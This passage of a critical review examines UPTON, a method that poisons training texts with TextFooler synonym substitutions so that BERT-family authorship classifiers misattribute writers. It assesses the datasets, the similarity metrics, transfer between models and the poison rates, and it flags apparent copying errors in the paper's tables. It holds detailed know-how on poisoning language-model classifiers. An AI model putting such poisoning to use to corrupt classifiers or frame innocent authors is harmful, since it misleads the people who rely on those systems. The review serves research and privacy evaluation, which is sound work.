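The measurements don't explain why the non-target shift is larger than the class-wide shift on all four datasets. It should be small, because each text altered without a target leaves its author's region by the easiest route, and movements in different directions partly cancel in the mean. Wang and colleagues attribute the small class-wide shift to the choice of a nearby target, but a text altered without a target should not have to move further than that. Perhaps distance in the 768 dimensions corresponds poorly to the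 number of words that TextFooler has to change.

The numbers also come from the surrogate, the model that TextFooler attacked. They confirm that the edits moved the texts as planned, but they don't show how the texts are arranged in a classifier that the attributor trains afterwards. With one author per dataset, the unusually high class-wide dispersion on WJO could be due to that writer or to the small training set.

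### Origins in image poisoning

The preprint presents its method as extending two image studies to text, the one by Fowl and colleagues and the earlier *Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, January 2021). Huang, Ma and colleagues added faint noise to photographs so that networks trained on them would perform badly on clean ones. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this the first notable attempt at making data unlearnable.

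Fowl and colleagues change an image so that a trained network gets it wrong, whereas Huang and colleagues change it so that a network in training gets it right too easily. The noise Huang and colleagues add minimises ℓ( f_θ(x + δ), y ), the loss on the true label, so there is no target class to choose. When the loss on an image is already near zero, the network has almost nothing left to learn from it. A textual equivalent would be to give Anna's posts some new feature that identifies her at once, so that the classifier can recognise them without learning her real habits. *UPTON* takes its method from Fowl and colleagues, whose two objectives have the same form as the two in the previous section.

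Wang and colleagues' class-wide poisoning is easy to confuse with what Huang and colleagues call "class-wise" noise. Class-wise noise adds the same pattern to every image of a class, x + δ_y, while "sample-wise" noise gives each image its own pattern. In class-wide poisoning, Anna's posts share a target author, but the edits differ from post to post.

Still, one of Huang and colleagues' comparisons supports the argument from consistency. They also tested noise that increases the loss, which is closer to what *UPTON* uses. The network learned CIFAR-10 well when each image had its own noise pattern, but its accuracy on clean images never rose above about 50% when all the images of a class shared one pattern. Huang and colleagues explain that shared noise is directly correlated with the label, so the network learns the noise instead of the content.

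Fowl and colleagues later got a very different result from individual patterns that increase the loss, reducing accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%. Both teams used the same type of network and the same limit on how much a pixel could change. One difference is that Huang and colleagues refined each pattern in 20 steps and Fowl and colleagues in 250. In Fowl and colleagues' own tests, accuracy was 16.53% after 50 steps, 9.87% after 100 and 6.25% after 250, so further refinement made the poison more effective. If the same is true of text, TextFooler produces weaker poison by stopping as soon as a post crosses the boundary. A platform might do more damage by continuing to substitute words after that point, but this would alter the post more heavily.

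The 2023 version of *UPTON* credits non-target and sample-wide poisoning to a study of text, *Adversarial Stylometry in the Wild* (Emmery, Kádár and Chrupała, 2021). This attribution looks too generous. The study's subtitle gives its subject as "lexical substitution attacks on author profiling", where profiling means predicting traits such as a writer's gender. Wang and colleagues' own preprint cites it as an example of attacking a classifier after training, which makes it a precedent for evasion. The word substitutions may well come from that study, but putting the altered texts into the training set has a clearer precedent in the work on images.

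## On which datasets are the attacks tested, and do the altered texts keep their meaning?

Wang and colleagues test their attacks on four collections of English prose. Random guessing is ten times as accurate on two of them as on Enron.

| Dataset | Type of text | Authors | Training texts per author (average) | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb10 | Film reviews | 10 | at least about 300 | 10% |
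| IMDb62 | Film reviews | 62 | at least about 300 | 1.6% |
| Enron | Work e-mails | 100 | at least about 300 | 1% |
| WJO | Opinion articles | 10 | 60 (600 in all) | 10% |

IMDb62 is a standard benchmark with 1,000 reviews by each of 62 contributors. (The abstract of the published version lists "IMDb64", apparently by mistake.) For IMDb10, Wang and colleagues took the ten most prolific contributors from a collection of 22,116 reviewers, excluding anyone in IMDb62. The Enron dataset contains e-mails that became public after the company's scandal, written by 100 people drawn from the employees with the most e-mails. WJO has 772 articles by the ten most active contributors to the opinion pages of *The Western Journal*. It is the smallest dataset but the closest to the intended use, since the publisher could have altered these articles before posting them.

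### Measuring accuracy

The attributor's classifier learns from one part of each dataset and then names the authors of texts it has not seen. With N test texts, its accuracy is

(1/N) Σ 1[ f(xᵢ) = yᵢ ],

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct name and 0 for a wrong one. The test texts are unaltered, because the platform never gets to edit a writer's anonymous work. *Clean accuracy* is the result after training on the original posts, and *poisoned accuracy* is the result after training on altered ones.

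The same accuracy can mean different things on different datasets. A classifier that is right 30% of the time does three times as well as chance on WJO, but thirty times as well on Enron. Wang and colleagues, in the abstract of the 2023 version, describe an accuracy of about 35% as impractical for the attributor. That may be true with ten columnists, but an employer with 100 suspects would learn a lot from a tool that names the right one a third of the time. Accuracy also doesn't count cases where the classifier ranks the true author second.

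The chance levels in the table also assume that every author wrote the same number of texts. This is true of IMDb62, but Wang and colleagues do not report whether it is true of the other datasets. If one columnist had written 30% of the WJO test articles, a classifier that always named that columnist would score 30% without learning anything about style.

The 2023 version does not state the size of any test set either. If WJO's test set consists of the 172 articles left after 600 go into training, the standard error of an accuracy of 30% is

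√(0.30 × 0.70 / 172) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 23% to 37%. Each author would have about 17 test articles, so the standard error for a single author would be about 11 points, far too large to tell whether the poisoning protects some columnists better than others.

Even the figure of 172 test articles is doubtful, because none of the WJO accuracies in the main results of the 2023 version equals a whole number of articles divided by 172. Wang and colleagues may have averaged several runs or set some of the articles aside for tuning. If they tested on only half of the 172, the standard error would rise to 4.9 points.

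Sampling error matters much less on the larger datasets. Ai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Whodunit?*, follow the usual practice of using 80% of the texts for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. On IMDb62 that leaves 6,200 test reviews and a standard error of 0.6 points. These calculations account only for chance in which texts end up in the test set. Training the same classifier twice can also give different results, and Wang and colleagues do not report in the 2023 version how many times they trained each one.

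### Topic as a cue to authorship

Columnists and office workers tend to have regular subjects. Riddell, Wang and Juola (2021) warn in *A Call for Clarity in Contemporary Authorship Attribution Evaluation* that a classifier tested on newspaper articles may pick up on each journalist's beat, even when its features seem unrelated to content. They tested a simple classifier that used only the frequencies of 512 function words. With 48 candidate authors, it correctly attributed 60% of held-out texts from the training collection. It correctly attributed 9.5% of new essays in which 21 of those authors all described their neighbourhood.

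The 9.5% figure represents two of 21 essays, so the size of that fall is less certain than it looks. The essays were also a different kind of writing from the training texts. In another of their tests, with 13 students, the same method did better on essays about a set topic (31%) than on held-out training texts (18%).

*The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis* (2020) gives stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. It argues that attribution experiments typically fail to control for the style of a subject area. According to Haining Wang's summary, the experiment kept the same authors but took each one's test texts from a fan-fiction setting that the training data had never linked with that author. The accuracy of a classifier based on three-character runs fell from 100% to 44.6%, and that of a different type of classifier fell from 98.9% to 67.4%.

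Some of what looks like personal style may also be register, the kind of language that suits a particular purpose. Wang's survey describes two columnists at the same newspaper, one who mostly told stories about past events and another who mostly explained things. An analysis of their function words told them apart, largely because of this difference. If the ten WJO columnists differ in the same way, a classifier could distinguish them on the opinion pages and still fail to identify which of them wrote an anonymous complaint to a regulator.

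Haining Wang, however, reports that in the study of two Greek newspaper writers mentioned earlier, the researchers also ran a test using only 22 measures unrelated to topic. A classifier could then no longer tell articles on culture from articles on politics, but its accuracy in identifying the author fell only from 96% to 93%. The task was easy because there were just two candidates, but the result suggests that a classifier can identify authors without information about topic.

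Suppose Anna writes signed columns about taxes and then publishes an anonymous article about safety at a local hospital. A classifier trained on her unpoisoned columns will probably recognise her less reliably from that article than from another tax column. Testing it on tax columns therefore overstates both her risk of being identified without poisoning and how much poisoning could lower the classifier's accuracy.

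A change of subject could raise or lower poisoned accuracy. Synonyms leave the subject of a column recognisable, so topic may be helping the poisoned classifier to identify the author, and the classifier would lose this help on the hospital article. But an attributor who expected a change of subject might choose a classifier that relies on function words and punctuation, which TextFooler hardly changes.

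Topic can still be a legitimate cue. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) points out that content is sometimes a good way to tell authors apart, and that fully separating it from style may be impossible. If Anna's anonymous article is also about taxes, the ordinary test is the right one. For an article on another topic, *UPTON* needs a second test, which its four datasets don't supply because each contains only one kind of writing and Wang and colleagues do not control for topic within it. An easy partial check would be to hide the topic words, as Stamatatos (2017) does in *Authorship Attribution Using Text Distortion* to improve attribution across topics, and then compare clean and poisoned accuracy on the remaining text.

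### Training and test texts from one source

Texts from one source can resemble each other in ways unrelated to topic. Válek and Hajič (2023), in *Problems of Authorship Classification*, studied 210 Czech books by 23 authors. They replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with part-of-speech labels, which removed most of the content, and cut the books into passages of about 1,000 words and punctuation marks. The classifier still partly learned to recognise books instead of authors. Its accuracy was 96% when passages from the same books appeared in both training and test sets, but when they held back one whole book per author for testing, it ranged from 77% to 92%, depending on the books chosen.

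Válek and Hajič limit this finding to texts long enough to cut into passages, and say it applies less to e-mails and tweets. But short texts can also be related. An e-mail may contain a signature or a quoted reply, several messages may belong to one conversation, and a columnist may write a series of articles about the same election. If such texts fall on both sides of the split, the classifier can match them without learning much about how the author writes elsewhere.

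The privacy problem that motivates *UPTON* involves this move to another venue, and perhaps to another form of writing. Haining Wang reports an experiment in which 21 American undergraduates each wrote in six genres on six topics. A classifier was right 94% of the time when it had never seen the test topic, and 82% of the time when it had never seen the test genre. Each dataset in *UPTON* keeps the genre the same in training and testing, so none shows how well the attributor would do after such a move, with or without poisoning.

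### The choice of authors

Attribution on IMDb62 is so easy that *Capturing Style in Author and Document Representation* (2024) calls it "more or less solved". The paper attributes this to the small number of authors, but that can't be the whole explanation. Ai and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on several datasets and got 97.2% on the 62 film reviewers but only 60.4% on a set of ten bloggers. Who the authors are and what they have written can matter more than how many there are.

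Ai and colleagues also found that models confuse authors who write similarly. The choice of targets in class-wide poisoning depends on such confusions. If the site had different columnists, Anna's nearest neighbour might be much closer or much further away, and the edits to her posts would change.

Riddell and colleagues warn that a random selection of employees from the Enron e-mails may include people with unusually distinctive styles, which alone can produce a small improvement in accuracy. Wang and colleagues partly address this problem by testing two sets of film reviewers with no one in common. But the two sets also differ in the number of authors, so a difference between their results could have more than one cause.

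A better check would repeat the whole attack on several groups of ten drawn from the 62 reviewers. At the 2022 preprint's speed of 16.97 seconds per text, class-wide poisoning of 3,000 reviews would take about 14 hours per group on a single process, plus the time to train the classifiers. It would also help to include people who write less, since Wang and colleagues chose the most active writers for IMDb10, Enron and WJO, and both the surrogate and the attributor have less to learn from with occasional contributors.

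### BERTScore

To check that the altered posts keep their meaning, Wang and colleagues use BERTScore, which compares two texts by means of the word vectors that a pretrained model such as BERT computes. It matches every word in one text with the most similar word in the other. If uᵢ are the m vectors of the original and vⱼ the n vectors of the altered text, then

R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(uᵢ, vⱼ)

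F = 2PR / (P + R).

In BERTScore, recall (R) is low if the altered text has lost something from the original, precision (P) is low if it has added something, and F combines the two. Identical texts score 1. Unrelated sentences usually score well above 0, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the altered text keeps 90% of the original's meaning.

In the 2023 version, when the attributor has only poisoned texts to train on (the *cold start*), class-wide poisoning averages between 95.3% and 97.3%, depending on the dataset, and sample-wide poisoning averages between 90.4% and 93.5%. Sample-wide poisoning probably has the lower average because a distant random target usually takes more substitutions. Non-target poisoning needs the fewest substitutions and averages 97.3% to 98.8% in the *warm start*, where the attributor already has clean texts and a trained model.

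These scores are high partly because most words don't change. In an invented 60-word review where each unchanged word scores 0.99 and each replacement 0.60, the average is 0.98 with one replacement and 0.94 with eight. If the eight replacements were poor enough to score only 0.30 each, the average would still be 0.90. The score therefore depends heavily on how many words the program replaced and only weakly on how good the replacements were.

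Averages over a dataset can also hide the most heavily edited posts. In the preprint's test on IMDb10, only 43.71% of posts reached their random targets, so many posts in a sample-wide set have only the lighter non-target edits. The 2023 version gives IMDb10 averages of 92.44% for sample-wide and 98.01% for non-target poisoning when the platform releases posts in batches. If the same share of posts reached their targets there, and the rest scored like ordinary non-target posts, the posts that reached their targets would average only about 85%. This rough estimate combines two versions of the study, but it suggests that posts with the full sample-wide edits could be damaged much more than the average implies.

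### A second similarity check that repeats earlier numbers

Wang and colleagues offer a second measure in an appendix to the 2023 version. They say that they took 500 pairs of original and altered texts from each dataset and compared them using both BERTScore and the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), the model that TextFooler uses to filter its substitutions. But the same appendix also gives BERTScores for the release of posts in batches, and every number in the comparison of the two measures appears there too:

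| Pair of values | Dataset in the comparison (BERTScore, then USE) | Strategy in the batch results (IMDb10, then IMDb62) |
|---|---|---|
| 98.01%, 97.42% | WJO | Non-target |
| 92.44%, 92.69% | IMDb10, and again IMDb62 | Sample-wide |
| 95.04%, 94.25% | Enron | Class-wide |

The BERTScore column repeats the IMDb10 results, and the USE column repeats the IMDb62 results, which are also BERTScores. The comparison also gives IMDb10 and IMDb62 identical scores, which would be odd for two sets of reviews by different people. Six different values match to two decimal places, in the same pairs, which is almost certainly a copying error.

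The comparison therefore isn't independent evidence that the texts kept their meaning. Wang and colleagues may well have calculated real USE scores and pasted in the wrong figures. But even correct scores would be weak evidence, because TextFooler rejects any substitution whose USE score is too low, so a high score would partly reflect that filter.

### The published samples and the GPT-3.5 rewrite

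Wang and colleagues publish samples that show the edits more clearly than the averages do. In the roughly 60-word review from the previous section, the single class-wide substitution changed under 2% of the words, and the eight sample-wide substitutions changed about 13%. A reader would be unlikely to notice one "really" in place of "very", but eight substitutions in a paragraph are much more likely to produce an awkward phrase.

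The 2023 version also compares class-wide poisoning with a rewrite by GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, on another sample, a light-hearted 87-word account of a Brady Bunch sequel. Class-wide poisoning made three changes: "glad" became "happy", one "film" became "movie", and "while" became "when". The last change slightly alters the sense, since two things that happened side by side now sound connected.

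Wang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to polish the text to conceal its authorship, and it rewrote almost everything. It replaced the chatty opening "Okay, I'm glad" with "Alright, it's satisfying to see". "Creepy sexual tension" became "an eerie undercurrent of ambiguous tension", which loses the point. The reviewer warned that the returning husband is "not who or what he appears to be". In the rewrite, only the situation is less simple than it seems, which removes the hint that he may be an impostor.

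Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-3.5 tends to remove signs of authorship but lower the quality of the original text. Their one example fits this conclusion but can't establish a tendency. They also prompted the model to conceal authorship without telling it to keep the wording where possible, which invited heavy changes. A fairer comparison would give both methods the same limit on changed words, use many texts, and include newer language models.

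### Voice, facts and consent

The words that TextFooler replaces first will include topic words and words that are distinctive only by chance in the training data, but also some of the author's favourite expressions. Replacing "shocking" with "startling" throughout Anna's columns barely affects their meaning, and the BERTScore stays high, but Anna may feel that the columns no longer sound like her. Wang and colleagues list writing style among the limitations of their method.

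An average can also hide small errors of fact. In an article of 885 words, changing "manslaughter" to "murder" could expose the publisher to a lawsuit, but even if the new word scored zero, the average would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points. TextFooler might not accept that particular substitution, but it can alter proper names, as the "melrose spot" example showed, and nothing in its procedure protects words inside quotation marks. A platform that used it on news articles could misquote the people its journalists had interviewed.

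The 2023 version reports no ratings by human readers, who would catch some of these errors. Bao and Carpuat used both automated measures and human evaluation to judge the quality of their rewritten texts. The writers themselves would be the most useful judges for *UPTON*, because the platform publishes the altered wording under their names and readers will hold them responsible for it.

A platform could show writers the proposed edits and let them reject any of them. This would address consent and catch many misquotations and factual errors. It could also weaken the poisoning, because TextFooler stops at the first combination of edits that fools the surrogate, and undoing even one may let the surrogate attribute the post to its true author again. Wang and colleagues do not test how much protection would remain after writers rejected some of the edits.

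## How far does accuracy fall when every training text is poisoned?

In the 2023 version of *UPTON*, class-wide poisoning lowers attribution accuracy from 72–99% on clean data to 29–39%. These results are for the cold start, in which the attributor has only poisoned posts to train on. Wang and colleagues altered 600 texts from WJO, 5,000 from IMDb10, 20,000 from IMDb62 and 30,000 from Enron, using BERT as the surrogate. They then trained two other attribution models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, on the altered texts. RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer on more text. DistilBERT is a smaller network trained to reproduce BERT's outputs.

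| Dataset | Attributor's model | Clean accuracy | Non-target | Sample-wide | Class-wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WJO | RoBERTa | 76.87% | 70.14% | 59.41% | 29.39% |
| WJO | DistilBERT | 71.54% | 61.08% | 62.80% | 35.61% |
| IMDb10 | RoBERTa | 98.65% | 74.53% | 68.45% | 39.02% |
| IMDb10 | DistilBERT | 98.17% | 70.83% | 66.82% | 34.79% |
| IMDb62 | RoBERTa | 95.23% | 77.48% | 71.41% | 31.27% |
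| IMDb62 | DistilBERT | 93.92% | 70.24% | 66.10% | 35.78% |
| Enron | RoBERTa | 89.93% | 66.36% | 65.10% | 34.55% |
| Enron | DistilBERT | 88.79% | 68.02% | 61.98% | 36.74% |

Wang and colleagues report that sample-wide poisoning lowered RoBERTa's accuracy on WJO by 10.46 percentage points, but the fall from 76.87% to 59.41% is 17.46 points. The printed figure therefore understates the effect of sample-wide poisoning. It matches the fall for DistilBERT under non-target poisoning on the same dataset, so it may be a copying error.

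Class-wide poisoning lowers accuracy by 36 to 64 percentage points, and the other two strategies lower it by 7 to 31. On WJO, the smallest dataset, accuracy under class-wide poisoning is at least 25 points below the next lowest, a gap much too large to be explained by the choice of test articles. The order of the other two strategies is less certain: sample-wide poisoning lowers accuracy more in seven of the eight comparisons, but with RoBERTa on Enron the difference is only 1.26 points. Neither of these two would stop someone determined to identify an author, who could still name the right one of 62 film reviewers about two times in three.

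### Accuracy compared with chance

After class-wide poisoning, RoBERTa is about 3 times as accurate as random guessing on WJO, 4 times on IMDb10, 19 times on IMDb62 and 35 times on Enron. The Enron result is a large drop from the clean classifier's 90 times, but the e-mails are still far from useless for attribution.

How much an attributor can learn from such a classifier depends on how its errors are distributed among the other candidates, which Wang and colleagues do not report. Suppose a whistle-blower among 100 employees publishes ten anonymous texts, and the classifier has an independent 0.35 probability of naming her for each one. If its errors are spread evenly over the other 99 employees, there is about a 91% chance that it names her at least twice, and a less than 20% chance that it names some other employee at least twice. The attributor could then identify her fairly reliably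 by pooling the results. But if most of the errors fall on one colleague, as we would expect if the targets formed a closed cycle, pooling would strengthen the case against an innocent person.

### Why accuracy stays near 35%

Class-wide accuracy is surprisingly similar across the datasets, and is about the same with 100 authors as with ten. If poisoning simply confused the classifier, accuracy should be lower with 100 authors, because there are more people to mix up.

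A possible explanation is that the classifier still recognises the authors whom nobody else's altered posts imitate. If each of n authors had a randomly drawn target, the expected share of such authors would be

(1 − 1/(n − 1))ⁿ⁻¹,

which is between 34% and 37% for ten, 62 or 100 authors. Suppose RoBERTa recognised these authors as well as it did before the poisoning and never recognised anyone else. With equal numbers of texts per author, its accuracy would be about 27% on WJO, 34% on IMDb10, 35% on IMDb62 and 33% on Enron. The real figures are all within five points of these. DistilBERT fits about as well except on WJO, where the same calculation gives 25% and the real accuracy was 36%.

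The match could be a coincidence, especially as the real targets were not random. The classifier might instead recognise every author about a third of the time, which would produce the same averages and be much fairer to the writers. Accuracy figures for each author would show which explanation is right, but Wang and colleagues chose to measure overall accuracy, partly because they were not comparing authors.

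### Differences from the 2022 preprint

In the 2022 preprint, the surrogate and the attributor's classifier were both BERT models. Class-wide poisoning reduced accuracy to between 19% and 36%, somewhat lower than in the 2023 version. The two versions differ far more on non-target poisoning. On WJO, it reduced accuracy to 37.78% in the preprint, compared with 70.14% for RoBERTa and 61.08% for DistilBERT in 2023.

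It makes sense that non-target poisoning would work best on a close copy of the surrogate, because its edits barely move a post across the surrogate's decision boundary, and another model's boundary may be slightly different. Wang and colleagues publish a sample film review in which the only non-target edit changed a double quotation mark to a single one. The same edit seems very unlikely to affect RoBERTa's prediction.

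The choice of model may not be the whole explanation. DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT, yet non-target poisoning harmed it much less on WJO than it harmed BERT in the preprint. Wang and colleagues may also have split the data or trained the classifiers differently in the two versions, and with only 600 training texts such details can matter. Repeating the 2023 cold start with BERT as the attributor's model would help separate these explanations, but the 2023 version does not include that test.

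### Transfer from the surrogate to the attributor's model

The poison transfers only if the attributor's model uses the same features as the surrogate. Suppose the platform adds "startling" and "reply" to Anna's posts because the surrogate associates them with Ben. A model that doesn't use these words as features will learn from the rest of each post, which is still Anna's own writing.

BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT probably detect many of the same features, because they process text in nearly the same way and were trained on similar material. However, poisoning is not consistently more effective against models more closely related to the surrogate. Class-wide poisoning lowered DistilBERT's accuracy by fewer points than RoBERTa's on three of the four datasets, even though DistilBERT was trained to imitate BERT, the surrogate's base model.

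Wang and colleagues also tried RoBERTa and DistilBERT as surrogates. They did this only on IMDb10, with a training set that was half clean and half poisoned, and obtained these accuracies:

| | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | – | 41.64% | 34.70% |
| RoBERTa | 32.99% | – | 40.28% |
| DistilBERT | 39.69% | 45.12% | – |

According to the caption, the rows are the attributor's models and the columns are the surrogates, but these labels are probably swapped. As captioned, the 41.64% in the first row is for a RoBERTa surrogate and a BERT attributor, but elsewhere Wang and colleagues report that figure for a BERT surrogate and a RoBERTa attributor under the same conditions. Swapping the labels creates another discrepancy, because the 34.70% beside it should then be 39.09%. Their other results give 34.70% for a training set that was three-quarters poisoned, so that figure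 probably comes from the wrong line.

Either way, all six accuracies are between 33% and 45%, far below the clean accuracies of about 98%. This supports Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the choice of surrogate matters little, as long as the attacker and the victim both use BERT-family models.

### Classifiers outside the BERT family

Wang and colleagues test only transformers because they assume an attributor would choose one for its accuracy. A comparison by Tyo and colleagues undermines this assumption. On IMDb62, which *UPTON* also uses, their classifier built on n-grams and similar counts reached 98.81% accuracy and BERT reached 98.80%. On a set of opinion articles by 13 *Guardian* writers, which resembles WJO, the n-gram classifier got every test article right and BERT got 84.23% right. The *Guardian* set has only about 34 articles per writer, but WJO is also small. An attributor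 with a collection like either of these would lose no accuracy by using the n-gram classifier instead of BERT.

A classifier that counts only function words should be hard to poison, because TextFooler skips stop words. But some common words change in Wang and colleagues' published samples. "Very" became "really", "while" became "when", and "had the pleasure of meeting" became "accept the pleasure of merging". Many stop-word lists include "very", "while" and "had", so TextFooler must have used a shorter list or applied its list inconsistently. A few such changes might affect the classifier's counts, but most of its evidence would be intact.

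This resistance would come with lower accuracy on clean text. Riddell and colleagues got 60% accuracy from function words with 48 authors, which is lower than a BERT model trained on clean text would usually get but well above RoBERTa's 35% on the poisoned Enron e-mails. The comparison is rough because the collections differ, but it suggests that an attributor who suspected poisoning might do better with a cruder method.

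The effect on classifiers that use character n-grams is harder to predict. With the spaces around it, "shocking" contains eight runs of three characters, and "startling" shares only two of them, so replacing "shocking" with "startling" removes six runs and adds seven. In a 60-word review of about 330 characters, one such replacement affects about 2% of the runs, and eight affect about 15%. A classifier that relies on thousands of different runs might barely be affected by the lighter edits of class-wide poisoning.

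On the other hand, the program may put the same few words into many of Anna's posts because the surrogate associates them with Ben. The letter sequences in those words would then become evidence for Anna, and an n-gram classifier could learn the false association as easily as BERT does. To find out which effect is stronger, someone would need to train an n-gram classifier on the altered posts and test it on clean ones, which takes little computing power compared with producing the poison.

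### The missing control

Wang and colleagues use the surrogate to choose the substitutions in all three of their strategies. They do not test the effect of replacing the same number of words with synonyms at random. Some loss of accuracy might occur simply because the training texts contain odd synonyms and the test texts do not.

The amount of editing is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy under class-wide poisoning. Sample-wide poisoning changes the texts more, with an average BERTScore of 91.68% on IMDb10 compared with 97.30% for class-wide, but it leaves RoBERTa's accuracy 29 points higher. A random-synonym control matters more for the weaker strategies. Non-target poisoning lowers RoBERTa's accuracy by only 6.73 points on WJO, and random synonyms might do the same.

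Another useful control would make consistent changes without consulting a surrogate. A program could give each author a small random set of preferred synonyms, always using "startling" in Anna's posts, for example, and "appalling" in Ben's. A classifier might then rely on these artificial habits and fail on clean texts, where they are absent. If this lowered accuracy as much as class-wide poisoning does, the platform would not need to run TextFooler for weeks. If it lowered accuracy much less, that would be good evidence that the effect depends on whose features an altered text borrows.

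### Replications and related attacks

A limited search found no replication of *UPTON*, no later study that uses it as a baseline, and no other poisoning attack on authorship attribution classifiers. The accuracy figures therefore come from one team, and the paper's two versions report accuracies that differ by more than 30 points on one test. Haining Wang's survey of defences mentions a study of poisoning in a footnote but does not test it, because the survey covers defences that change the anonymous text.

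Research on making text unlearnable has continued for other tasks. *Make Text Unlearnable* (2023) adapts to text the error-minimising method that Huang and colleagues used on photographs. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method looks for a replacement word whose vector e minimises

eᵀ∇ℓ,

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the vector of the word at that position. This estimates which replacement would lower the loss the most without trying each one in the text. The method then extracts simple patterns from the altered texts, and Li and colleagues report that these still work on models the poisoner has not seen. If the label were an author's name, such a pattern would resemble the artificial habits in the control described above.

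RegText, the method in *Towards Operationalizing Right to Data Protection* (2024), also aims to work regardless of which model the other party trains. It adds uncommon words that are representative of the task, so that a model learns misleading associations with them. The paper defines data as unlearnable when a model learns the altered training texts well but fails on clean test texts. Wang and colleagues' main results cover only performance on clean test texts. Accuracy on the altered training posts would help show whether the attributor's classifier had learned false cues or had learned less. *TextCloak* (2026), which extends this line of work to large language models, discusses both methods in its review of unlearnable text but does not mention *UPTON* there.

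Programmers also have recognisable styles, and *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning* (2019) attacks classifiers that use them to identify who wrote a program. The attack is a form of evasion, because it rewrites the program whose author wants to stay hidden and leaves the training data unchanged. It works without knowledge of the type of classifier, but it requires submitting many versions of the program and using the scores returned. With the targeted form of the attack, a malware developer could make her code look like an innocent programmer's.

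## What happens when only some texts or some authors are poisoned?

A platform that starts poisoning its posts cannot recall the ones it has already published. Someone who copied them has clean texts and may have trained an accurate classifier on them before the first poisoned post appears, a situation called a warm start. Wang and colleagues claim in the abstract of the published version of *UPTON* that poisoning "remains effective" against such a classifier. Their 2023 accuracy figures support the claim for class-wide poisoning but not for the other two strategies.

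### The warm start in the 2023 version

Wang and colleagues split each training set in two. They left the first part clean and trained both the surrogate and the attributor's classifier on it. This part held 310 articles from WJO, 1,000 reviews from IMDb10, 5,000 from IMDb62 and 10,000 e-mails from Enron. They then used the surrogate to alter texts from the second part and varied the *poison rate*, which is

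poisoned texts / (poisoned texts + clean texts).

With 1,000 clean reviews, poison rates of 25%, 50% and 75% correspond to about 333, 1,000 and 3,000 altered ones. Class-wide poisoning gave these accuracies:

| Dataset | Attributor's model | Clean accuracy, as listed | 25% poisoned | 50% poisoned | 75% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WJO | RoBERTa | 76.87% | 41.58% | 35.75% | 32.86% |
| WJO | DistilBERT | 71.54% | 50.20% | 42.02% | 36.81% |
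| IMDb10 | RoBERTa | 98.65% | 58.01% | 41.64% | 36.18% |
| IMDb10 | DistilBERT | 98.17% | 54.86% | 39.09% | 34.70% |
| IMDb62 | RoBERTa | 95.23% | 49.39% | 43.00% | 39.45% |
| IMDb62 | DistilBERT | 93.92% | 55.17% | 44.92% | 41.29% |
| Enron | RoBERTa | 89.93% | 54.80% | 38.11% | 32.16% |
| Enron | DistilBERT | 88.79% | 42.44% | 45.37% | 39.11% |

Most of the damage occurs at the lowest poison rate, 25%. At that rate, RoBERTa has already lost between 61% and 82% of the accuracy it loses at 75%. The remaining clean texts also seem to help the attributor surprisingly little. On IMDb10 and Enron, RoBERTa does slightly worse when a quarter of its texts are clean than in the cold start, when none are.

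Non-target and sample-wide poisoning barely changed accuracy. All 48 results, across both models, four datasets and three poison rates, were within 3.6 percentage points of the listed clean accuracy, and 20 were above it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the weakly altered texts act as adversarial examples that make the classifier more robust. Their example is a rise from 95.23% to 95.86% on IMDb62, which is small enough to be chance.

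### Why scattered edits fail against clean texts

The weaker strategies lowered accuracy in the cold start, so the protection must come from the clean texts. Suppose the attributor holds 20 clean posts by Ben that use his favourite words, and the platform releases 30 altered posts that use the same words. Under class-wide poisoning, all 30 might carry Anna's name. Ben's words would then appear more often under her name than under his, and a classifier that relied on these counts would attribute his anonymous writing to her. Under sample-wide poisoning, ten of the altered posts would carry Anna's name, ten Carla's and ten Dan's. Ben's 20 posts would still be the largest group, so the classifier would still attribute his anonymous writing to him.

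More generally, let c be the number of clean posts by Ben, k the number of altered posts that resemble his, and n the number of authors. If all the altered posts carry one name, they outnumber Ben's when

k > c.

If they are spread evenly over all the other authors, each name has only k/(n − 1) of them, and the condition becomes

k > (n − 1)c.

With 62 authors, scattered poisoning would need 61 times as many posts to have the same effect. In the cold start, c is zero, so even scattered posts can outnumber the genuine ones.

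Wang and colleagues similarly argue that a classifier probably treats the sample-wide texts as noise because they are scattered over many authors' regions.

Non-target poisoning probably fails for a different reason: its small edits often don't mislead models other than the surrogate. A RoBERTa model trained on clean posts may still attribute most of the altered posts correctly. If so, its loss on them is already small, and further training on them changes the model little.

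### The starting accuracy

The clean accuracies in the table match those in the cold start to two decimal places, even though the warm-start classifiers had only between a fifth and about half as many clean texts to learn from. Eight exact matches cannot be a coincidence, and Wang and colleagues probably reused the earlier figures. The paper therefore doesn't show how accurate the attributor's classifier was before the poisoned texts were added.

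If the classifier trained on clean articles was less accurate than the table suggests, class-wide poisoning did less damage, and the other strategies may have helped the classifier. Suppose RoBERTa was 65% accurate after training on 310 clean WJO articles. Non-target poisoning at a 75% rate would then have raised its accuracy by about 12 points, to 76.95%. This would be plausible, because the altered articles still contain most of their authors' habits and would have given the classifier more examples of them.

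Another passage in the same paper suggests that the gap may be large. In their test of releasing posts in batches, Wang and colleagues report that a clean model needs 1,000 IMDb10 reviews to reach about 50% accuracy. The clean part of the warm start also contains 1,000 IMDb10 reviews. If the attributor's classifier started near 50%, then its accuracy rose to 58.01% at the lowest poison rate. A start that low seems unlikely, since 100 reviews per author should be enough to tell ten prolific reviewers apart much more reliably. But 1,000 clean reviews can't produce both about 50% accuracy and a much higher figure unless the classifiers were trained differently.

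### Too few articles in WJO

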